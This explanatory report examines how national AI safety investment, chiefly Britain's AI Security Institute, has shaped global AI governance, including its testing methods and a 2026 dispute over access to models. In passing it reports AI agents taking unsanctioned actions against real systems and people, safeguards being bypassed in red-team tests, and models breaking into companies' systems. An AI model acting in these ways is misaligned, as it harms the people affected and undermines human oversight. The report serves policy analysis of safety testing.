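# AI safety and security as a pillar of national strategy: what early government investment has bought in global AI governance

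## What a national safety pillar is and how its influence can be judged

A national AI strategy is a government's public plan for what it wants from artificial intelligence and what it will do and spend to get it. Most strategies group their actions and money under a few main goals, or pillars, such as research, skills, computing power or the use of AI in business. Since 2017, and especially since 2023, several governments have made AI safety one of these pillars. They have funded research, founded testing institutes and hosted summits, partly to protect their own citizens and partly in the hope that other countries and AI companies would follow rules these governments had helped write.

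Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that the number of countries with a formal AI strategy is still growing. Developing countries produced more than half of the new strategies adopted in 2025, and a common theme was "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's control over the AI it depends on. The European Union's joint plan, which dates from 2018, aims for combined investment of at least €20 billion a year by 2030, according to the OECD's *Tracking Europe's progress on AI*.

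### Safety, security and the frontier

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. AI security is the part of AI safety that deals with national security and crime, such as AI-enabled cyber attacks or help with biological and chemical weapons. A model that helps a terrorist make a toxin is both a safety and a security problem, while one that accidentally deletes a hospital's records is only a safety problem. Several governments now prefer the term "security", and Britain's AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The list of what an institute tests is a better guide than its name to whether its work has changed.

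A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. That standard changes as models improve, which makes it awkward to write into law. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based body, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used California's threshold to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but by outside estimates neither had reached that threshold as of July 2026.

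Training frontier models takes enormous computing power, which very few firms own, so most of these models come from a few companies in the United States and China. In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Kendall (2026), said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. AI talent is also concentrated. The United States still has more of it than any other country, although Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89 per cent since 2017.

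Most of the governments with an early safety programme are middle powers, states with diplomatic and technical weight but without the largest AI companies. Schwab and colleagues write that each must "govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". A middle power can still regulate how its own hospitals or banks use a model, but it has much less control over the training run, when developers determine what the model can do.

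A government needs evaluations to learn what a model can do. These are structured tests of a model's abilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. For example, testers might give a model access to a simulated company network and count how many steps of an attack it completes. In red teaming, a dedicated team looks for ways to make the model misbehave. Evaluations can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account in which AISI recorded nineteen events, over ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Test results are most useful before a model is released to the public, so testers want pre-deployment access. Where no law requires this access, the company decides who gets it.

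### What a government can do early

Governments have mostly tried seven instruments. Several result in voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company or a state that no law enforces.

| Instrument | What the government does | What it should yield abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | Pays for posts, grants and computing time | Methods that foreign scientists use, and former students in foreign laboratories and ministries |
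| Technical institute | Hires specialists to evaluate models and advise ministers | A template for other governments, early access to models, and evidence that others rely on |
| Testing tools | Publishes software and sets of test questions | Foreign testers and companies who measure the same things in the same way |
| Summits | Chooses the guests and the agenda, and drafts the declaration | Voluntary commitments, and a say in which risks count as urgent |
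| Shared science | Funds international reports and expert panels | A common account of the risks from which negotiators start |
| Standards work | Sends experts to international standards bodies | Technical specifications that contracts and laws later refer to |
| Law | Puts duties and penalties on anyone who sells in its market | Foreign companies that comply to keep their customers, and foreign parliaments that borrow the text |

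Governments have mostly used non-binding instruments. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 per cent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings, and only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The World Internet Conference report found a similar pattern in 24 countries. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, fewer than 40 per cent had them for red teaming and safety audits, and roughly a fifth had them for controlling risks at deployment. So far, most of these states have built ways to learn about models. Theorists disagree about whether that is enough to influence anyone abroad.

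### The argument from expertise

Kendall made the official case for the investment, arguing that a country that wants real leverage has to be "a keystone in the global tech architecture", a partner that others cannot do without. She cited AISI, which had just checked Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could discover new software vulnerabilities.

The underlying argument is that whoever builds expertise first writes the first draft, and later texts start from it. When a new problem arrives, most ministries have nobody who can say what a dangerous capability is or how to test for one. They need a definition in time for the next meeting, so they will probably use one that already exists.

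*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives a general account of this process. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes a life cycle in three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs" persuade some states to adopt a new standard. Many norms never get past this stage, but if enough states adopt one, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other states then join, often without pressure at home, because they want to belong and to look legitimate. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

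Much in this account is encouraging for a middle power. The first states to adopt a norm need not be powerful. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and one of the main ways these organisations influence others is through expertise. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where ecologists succeeded partly by persuading governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded colleagues. Governments seem to be doing something similar when they found AI safety institutes whose staff share methods and concerns across countries.

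The conditions for tipping are harder to meet. It rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm, or about 64 of the 193 members of the United Nations. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and then some forty-eight more adopted it in twenty years. Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France produced land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 mattered more than support from a country that had never made or used them.

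For norms about how companies train frontier models, the critical states are the United States and China. Unanimity is not essential, since the land-mine ban spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. The political scientist Margarita Petrova goes further and argues that the bans on land mines and cluster munitions took off because great powers opposed them. The comparison with AI is limited, because a state that joins a mine ban gives up its own mines, while sixty states without a frontier company could agree on a training rule and not change a single training run. Norms about what governments themselves do, such as how they test models or which ones they buy, are easier to establish because every state that adopts one changes its own practice.

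*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) attributes Singapore's influence to interoperable rules, which are compatible with those of several larger powers, so others can adopt them piece by piece without choosing a side.

### The argument from market size and law

In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) explained the spread of rules differently, arguing that the European Union can regulate world markets alone, without treaties or threats. A company that wants European customers must meet European rules, and if running two versions of its product costs more than running one, it applies those rules everywhere, which is the de facto effect. The de jure effect follows when foreign legislatures adopt similar laws, often after lobbying by companies that already comply and want their domestic rivals to carry the same burden.

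Five conditions must hold together for a jurisdiction's rules to spread abroad, Bradford (2021) explained in an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, regulators with real capacity, and the political will to make strict rules. It must also regulate something that cannot move to another country, such as a consumer market rather than capital. Finally, it must be hard for companies to vary their products or conduct between markets, for legal, technical or economic reasons. The standard example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, while California and Brazil passed privacy laws inspired by it.

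In the account Bradford (2014) gives in *Exporting Standards*, regulating early does not by itself give a country influence. Where two regulators with equally large markets disagree, Bradford expects the stricter one to prevail. Expertise matters as part of regulatory capacity, but a country with a small market cannot export its standards this way, however good its scientists are.

Whether the mechanism works for AI depends largely on the fifth condition, and Schwab and colleagues report a live dispute over it. One view is that developers can easily vary compliance by market. They can keep the trained model, which is the expensive part, identical everywhere and supply detailed documentation in Europe but thin documentation elsewhere. The opposing view is that companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024 end up following it worldwide, because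 its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would be costly. Both views can be right about different duties, since a disclosure rule is easy to confine to Europe but a rule that requires safer training is not.

Crum doubts that any single rule-setter will emerge. Because regulators are so unsure what works for AI, he expects them to watch one another and copy selectively, with the EU learning as much from others as they learn from it. If so, two countries may end up with similar rules without either having led.

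The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, rejects the bet as a way to steer how American and Chinese companies develop their models. In his view, foreign rules constrain powerful companies only while the subject is technical and obscure enough for mid-level officials to settle quietly. He argues that this is no longer true of AI, and that a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can enlist the US government against it. He wants middle powers to focus on defences against misuse and on their own economies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) name adoption of frontier AI as the race that such countries can win.

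If influence comes from expertise, institutes and testing methods should spread from whichever country developed them first, whatever the size of its market. If Bradford is right, companies should change their conduct mainly where a large market has binding law. Leicht's view implies that even Europe's law will give way once it hurts an American company badly enough.

### Telling influence from coincidence

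Influence here means a change in what other governments or AI companies do that is traceable to one country's text, tool, evidence or institution. Tracing that change is difficult, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a country called Varland opens an AI testing institute in January 2024. That November it hosts a summit where forty governments sign a declaration that developers should test models before release. By the end of 2025, six of those governments have their own institutes and two AI companies have begun publishing test results. Varland's minister announces that the country has set the world standard.

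The press release left out several facts. Most of the ministers came because the American delegation was coming. The declaration asked signatories only for what they were already doing. In the summer of 2024 criminals had used a new model to shut down a port, and governments everywhere wanted testers after that. Twenty similar countries stayed away from the summit, and three of them (15 per cent) also founded institutes, the same rate as among those that attended. The two companies published their results because a group of banks had made it a condition of buying. Varland's only influence in this account was on one of the six new institutes, whose founding law repeats Varland's list of tests word for word and whose first director had spent a year on loan to Varland's institute.

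The method is process tracing, which means following a decision back through drafts, budgets and staff movements, and asking what would have happened anyway. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms help the investigator because they prompt people to justify their actions, which leaves a long trail of communication. They also distinguish the existence of a norm from changes in behaviour. For example, the United States showed that it recognised the new norm against land mines when it explained why it still needed them in Korea, but it kept the mines there.

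Five signs would count as evidence of influence, some of them stronger than others.

1. Other governments copy the institution. Good evidence is a founding document that names the original, or the same mandate and structure together with an exchange of staff. A matching name with no budget behind it means little. Nor does every body that works on AI descend from a foreign model: Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governance bodies they mapped hold mandates older than general-purpose AI.

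2. Others adopt the text or the tool. A foreign law might reuse a definition, or foreign testers might run the software in their daily work. The place of adoption matters. In the same twenty jurisdictions, definitions of general-purpose AI cluster in guidance and strategy documents, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do without one. A borrowed phrase in a strategy paper is cheap.

3. Companies change what they do. A developer might delay a release, add a safeguard or alter its own tests because of a government's finding or rule. Comparing company documents over time is one way to check. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies, while only Mistral, a European firm, referred explicitly to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. Privacy policies are not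 where a rule about dangerous capabilities would first show up, so this says more about how to look than about the Act's effect on safety.

4. The country keeps its access to models and meetings. Access is closer to a precondition of influence than to influence itself, since a guest can sit in the room and change nothing. It does show that companies and larger states find the country useful. The telling moment comes when a company or a foreign government has a reason to refuse, and it becomes clear whether the access rested on goodwill, on contract or on law.

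5. The result survives a change of government, at home or abroad. New ministers often drop their predecessors' projects, so an institute or a rule that outlasts its founders has probably become useful to people who owe them nothing. Here too the substance counts for more than the name, because a new government can keep an institute open and give it different work. The oldest of the AI safety institutes dates only from 2023, but elections have already put several of them to this test.

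## The United Kingdom, 2023 to 2025: the first state AI safety institute

Britain founded the first state body for testing frontier models with money originally announced for a broader set of aims. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models, the large general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT, and on procurement for public services, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers hoped to raise productivity and give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. Making the country a "global standard bearer for AI safety" was one of many other aims.

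By June safety had become a higher priority. Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the government's AI taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as a key focus for the months before a global summit that autumn. Hogarth answered directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, an arrangement borrowed from Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce. He agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. AI companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department employed only one AI researcher when he arrived.

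Viscount Camrose, a minister, later told a UK Parliament committee that the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, in tone if not in substance. Camrose said much of the government's effort since then had gone into the taskforce, the institute that grew out of it and the summit.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the reasons for the change. Most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge that only governments can lawfully hold. For example, a tester must know what works to judge a model's advice on a nerve agent. Britain had strong universities and intelligence agencies but few large AI companies of its own, so this was work it could do well. Ministers also expected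 safety to bring domestic benefits, because people and businesses adopt technology more readily when they trust it.

### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The summit's main diplomatic achievement was getting the United States and China to sign the same text about catastrophic risk.

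*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) commits its signatories to rather little. They recognise that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They say developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encourage them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The governments themselves resolve to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to their own circumstances, support a research network and meet again in 2024.

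The text contains no threshold, deadline or duty to test, so a government could sign it without changing anything it did. The 29 countries that signed are also less than half the number at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of British influence on conduct, but better evidence of influence over the agenda. Britain chose frontier risk as the subject, and the meeting led to two lasting projects: a series of further summits and an international review of the science.

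On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed to collaborate with companies on testing new models before and after release. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not in this group. The governments also planned to work towards shared testing methods and, eventually, shared standards.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that, in that agreement, governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies present developed their models in the United States, so Britain's role depended on a second clause, about collaboration with other governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Britain had no prior claim to test American models, so it needed to be good enough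 at testing for the companies and the US government to want its help.

Sunak told reporters that the public would no longer have to rely on companies "marking their own homework". But the agreement was voluntary. According to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*, he expected binding requirements to become necessary but wanted to move quickly without laws.

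### Money, people and computing power

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on the summit's last day. The taskforce's research team became the new institute, and Hogarth remained its chair. The taskforce's other work, on AI in public services and on British capabilities, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) but outside AISI. AISI is a directorate of DSIT and is not a separate legal entity.

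The most quoted figure for British spending, £100 million, probably overstates what the country first spent on AI safety. Ministers cited the full sum when they claimed that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country, but seven months earlier they had earmarked the same money for infrastructure and procurement. The claim may still have been true, since other governments were spending so little.

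The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until 2030, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. According to veda.ng, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put AISI's budget at about £50 million a year in October 2024, when most other institutes had around $10 million. The AI Security Institute itself now puts it at £66 million per financial year.

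The 2025 Spending Review allotted AISI £240 million out of a £2 billion package for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the package runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so AISI's share averages £60 million a year. That budget is secure but not growing. A new Sovereign AI Unit, set up to back British AI companies, was to receive up to £500 million, about twice as much as AISI. The Labour government, which replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, kept and funded its predecessors' institute while making economic growth the main purpose of its AI policy.

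AISI grew quickly. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and DSIT (2026) reported over 100 technical staff in its accounts for the year to March 2026. Several leaders came from the companies whose models AISI tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had also worked in industry. The founding plans provided for secondments from companies and charities, and in 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. Such hiring brings in knowledge that a ministry could not develop in a year, but it also means that AISI's testers and the developers they test belong to the same small professional community.

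AISI received priority access to computers that it shares with other researchers. At the launch, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised it access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network that would include the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI launched in July 2025, according to DSIT. AISI now says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing capacity, but that figure is the value of the whole public programme, not an addition to AISI's budget.

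### How AISI tests a model

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, and AISI regularly does so to keep track of what is available. To test a model still in development, it needs the company's agreement. The company then usually gives testers a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers. According to *Safety first?* (2024), a critical study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research charity, this arrangement did not let AISI see the data on which a company had trained its model. Testers can run their existing tests in a few days and, if they have several weeks, design new ones for the model.

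AISI then applies several methods, because each catches things that the others miss. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, describe three of them:

- Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick reading of what it knows.
- Red teams of threat specialists take the model through realistic scenarios in depth.
- Human uplift studies resemble medical trials. Novices or students attempt a task related to some harmful activity, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers compare how far each group gets.

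Uplift studies are the slowest of the three, but they come closest to what a government needs to know, because a model may answer every question on a virology exam and still give a determined person nothing they couldn't find in a library. The AI Safety Institute also runs agent evaluations, in which a model makes longer plans and uses tools such as a web browser with little supervision.

Most of this work has covered four subjects. In cyber security, testers check whether a model can find flaws in code or write malicious software. In biology and chemistry, they look for knowledge and practical help that would let more people make a weapon. Tests of autonomy cover a model's ability to do AI research by itself, copy itself and evade human control. Testers also attack the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, and record how much effort it takes to break them.

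The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested 16 models in its first year and more than 30 by spring 2026. It found that models could complete 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent by late 2025. The first model able to complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years of experience arrived in 2025. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards have also improved, but AISI's experts could get round every one they tested over two years.

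The company receives the findings and can use them to strengthen its safeguards before or after release. AISI does not certify any model as safe, and from the start the government ruled out making it responsible for release decisions. Sharing findings with companies is Britain's most direct form of influence but also the hardest to prove, because the conversations are mostly private and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company changed a model because of AISI or would have made the same change anyway.

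AISI publishes only part of its work. It withholds results that might help an attacker, and shares some of them with allied governments. Its first published technical results, in May 2024, came from tests on models already on the market and found that even basic tricks could defeat their safeguards. That November, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the general trends across two years of testing.

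By the spring of 2024, accounts differed on whether companies had kept their promise of access. Citing press reports, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it requested to their latest models. Research Professional News reported that a House of Commons committee praised AISI's team that May but expressed "major concern" about access to future models. The same month, Hogarth described "real engagement" from the leading companies and said that AISI had tested one frontier model before its release. These accounts could all be true if some companies cooperated earlier than others. Ilott and Leung listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among AISI's partners in November 2024, and DSIT reported in 2026 that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers.

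A company can still decline to renew an agreement. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared the arrangement to a medicines regulator that cannot refuse approval and tests drugs by standards the manufacturers set. It wanted powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block a dangerous release. It also doubted that testing a model on its own reveals much about the safety of a product built on it, since developers keep changing products after the test and people use them in settings that no laboratory reproduces.

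The government could answer the first objection by saying that it had testers at work within months, when a bill would have taken a year or more, and that a company may show more to testers who cannot punish it. The second objection is harder to answer. It applies less to biological weapons, where the model's knowledge is itself the danger, than to discrimination in hiring or bad medical advice, where the harm depends almost entirely on how people use the product.

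### What other countries took up

Britain's most visible influence on other governments was the institute itself. The OECD describes AISI as the model for the institutes that the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore later set up. By November 2024, ten such bodies were forming an international network.

The American institute does not fit this account well. The British government announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute on the day AISI opened, so the United States had decided to create its own institute before it could see how the British one worked. American officials may have learned from the taskforce, or the two governments may have reached the same solution independently. British influence on the later institutes is more plausible, and there are signs of exchange between institutes. Britain and the United States signed an agreement on compatible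 testing in April 2024 and carried out several joint exercises within the year. In May 2024, Britain and Canada agreed to create routes for secondments between their institutes.

Britain also paid to organise the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review agreed at Bletchley. The government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, and AISI provided the secretariat. The review was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give negotiators an agreed account of the science. The International AI Safety Report summarises existing research, sets out where scientists disagree and makes no policy recommendations. An interim edition involving representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition came out before the Paris summit of February 2025. Later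 editions have involved over 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 governments.

Participation on that scale shows that governments value the report. It is harder to show that any of them acted differently because of it. The ban on recommendations probably made broad participation possible, but it also makes it difficult to trace a policy back to the report. The clearest use so far is in Britain, where ministers cited the 2025 edition to explain why the institute should keep studying loss of human control.

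The evidence of adoption is stronger for Inspect, the software AISI uses to run its evaluations. Testers define the tasks, the tools the model may use and how to score the results, and can then run the same test on models from different companies. AISI released Inspect as free, open-source software in spring 2024 and added dozens of ready-made evaluations in November. Ilott and Leung reported that other governments and some leading developers were using it by then, but did not name them. DSIT now calls it "an international reference point".

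Those are AISI's own accounts of its success, so they deserve some caution, but the adoption of its testing software suggests that other organisations find it useful. A laboratory that builds its tests in Inspect also adopts some of AISI's choices about what a test is and how to record one, which makes its results easier to compare with AISI's. A small country might set a technical standard this way without a treaty or a large market. However, this influence is limited to how people measure models, and a company can measure a danger with AISI's methods and still release the model.

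AISI also funds outside research. In 2024 it opened a programme on society's resilience to AI, with £8.5 million overall and about 20 projects expected in the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. A £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which AISI funds with a coalition of partners and which supports research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. AISI announced that by February 2026, when new partners joined, the project had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects to fund. The partners' money is a sign that they trust AISI's judgement. It is too early to tell whether developers will use any of the research.

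### From safety to security

On 11 February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit. The British government agreed with much of the text, but thought it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics replied that Britain, which had hosted the first summit, was weakening its claim to bring countries together on AI.

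Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. Its scientists would study chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and threats to human control. They would not look into freedom of speech or decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and added that the tests were not a barrier to entering the British market.

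How much changed is disputed. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth told reporters that the focus had been on security from the start, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. The founding documents do not support this. In November 2023 the government named societal impacts as one of four priorities for evaluation, and listed biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy under that heading. The institute may never have put much effort into these subjects, but they were part of its remit, which no longer includes bias.

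Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the cut, as reported in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle through AISI. Kyle (2025) responded to part of this concern in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, saying that other parts of the department would deal with bias. They would do so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for technical solutions, and through work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they use. The move left work on bias without AISI's staff or its access to unreleased models.

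AISI still studies alignment, loss of control, AI's influence on people's opinions and the resilience of society, none of which is security work in a narrow sense. In 2023 the government defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack or theft, but by 2025 it was using the term mainly for protecting the country from people who misuse AI, and at times from the AI systems themselves.

The new American administration was hostile to much of what was called AI safety, so the new name suited the politics and may have helped the institute keep its partners. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes an agreement with Anthropic, announced the same day as the new name, on using AI to help the economy grow. The agreement gave AISI's parent department a commercial interest in a company whose models AISI tests. Nothing suggests that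 it affected any result, but it gave ministers one more reason to avoid a dispute over access.

### The promised law

Both parties had said that the voluntary system would not last. Sunak expected binding requirements eventually, although his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a UK Parliament committee in December 2023 that no AI bill would come in that session. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In October 2024 Clark (2024), a junior minister, repeated that promise in *Artificial Intelligence* and said that the government would also establish the institute in law through an Act of Parliament. Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan as a step towards "the power and independence" that AISI needed. In early 2025 a Treasury minister reaffirmed the plan in the UK government's *FST letter on AI governance*.

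Ministers never settled in public what a statutory footing for AISI would contain, and it need not have included a power to compel companies. During 2025 they stopped promising to put the institute on a statutory footing. When an MP asked in March about regulatory powers for the institute, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, spoke of an ambition to bring forward legislation. Asked in July whether AISI would receive statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described AISI's research. At the end of 2025, companies could still lawfully withhold unreleased models from British testers.

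## The United Kingdom in 2026: losing and regaining access to American models

In April 2026 AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Kendall cited when she argued that Britain should be a partner others cannot do without. AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access, and other governments asked to learn from its work. A ministry that hears of a model that can find new vulnerabilities in widely used software must decide whether to warn its banks, hospitals and power companies, and without its own testers it must rely on the developer's claims when it does.

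This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the argument from expertise. Britain had not built the model and had no legal right to see it, but it had spent three years hiring people who could test such models. The requests show that other governments wanted British evidence, but not that any government acted differently because of it, which influence would require.

AISI's standing stayed high over the next few months. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile in The Star, reported that AISI's red team had recently needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, joined his cabinet. In August Narayan told Sandle, a Reuters journalist, that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model. That access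 still depended on voluntary agreements, and Narayan said the government would consider regulation if that came to seem a better option.

### The access dispute

On 9 September the technology press reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) pointed out that the company had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) said that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, which made it sound like the company's own choice.

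Another possible explanation comes from Anthropic's announcement of the model. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the company had limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham and President Trump met at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

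A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is a reasonable concern when a model is good at finding vulnerabilities, because anyone who has it can look for holes in American networks before the owners have closed them. The White House was weighing these risks after a series of incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. That summer, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests.

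The second reason was ownership. The official said the policy applied "because they're American companies" and had covered every new frontier model. Unlike a security review, which ends once the owners have patched their systems, a policy based on nationality has no natural end and would also cover models with no hacking ability. The claim that this was settled policy seems inconsistent with AISI's early access to Mythos Preview in April, unless US agencies had reviewed that model first as well. Earlier in the year, the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

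Anthropic appears to have complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. OpenAI's response is less clear. It declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is uncertain whether AISI saw GPT-6 Sol or Luna before their launch.

AISI could test Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models after their launch, as any customer could, but by then its findings could not affect the release. It could not test Mythos 5.1 this way because Anthropic had not released it in Britain.

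Britain had no formal means of objecting. AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and neither its access agreements with the developers nor the 2024 testing agreement with the United States prevented the interruption. Critics of the voluntary system had mostly worried that a company would choose to stop cooperating. In September it became clear that access also required the consent of the company's home government, even when the company was willing.

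### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. No official reason has emerged. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

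The lobbying may well have worked, but the story makes a British minister look good, and other explanations fit the timing. US agencies may have finished reviewing the September models, so the request had served its purpose. The administration was also becoming more open to some oversight. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters read the reversal as another sign of a softer stance. The companies may also have pressed for the change, since Anthropic had already said it wanted to widen access quickly.

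How to judge the British investment depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the US government restored access because it valued AISI's findings or its relationship with the UK, three years of spending helped to win that access back. If access returned only because a review ended, the UK could face another delay with the next powerful model.

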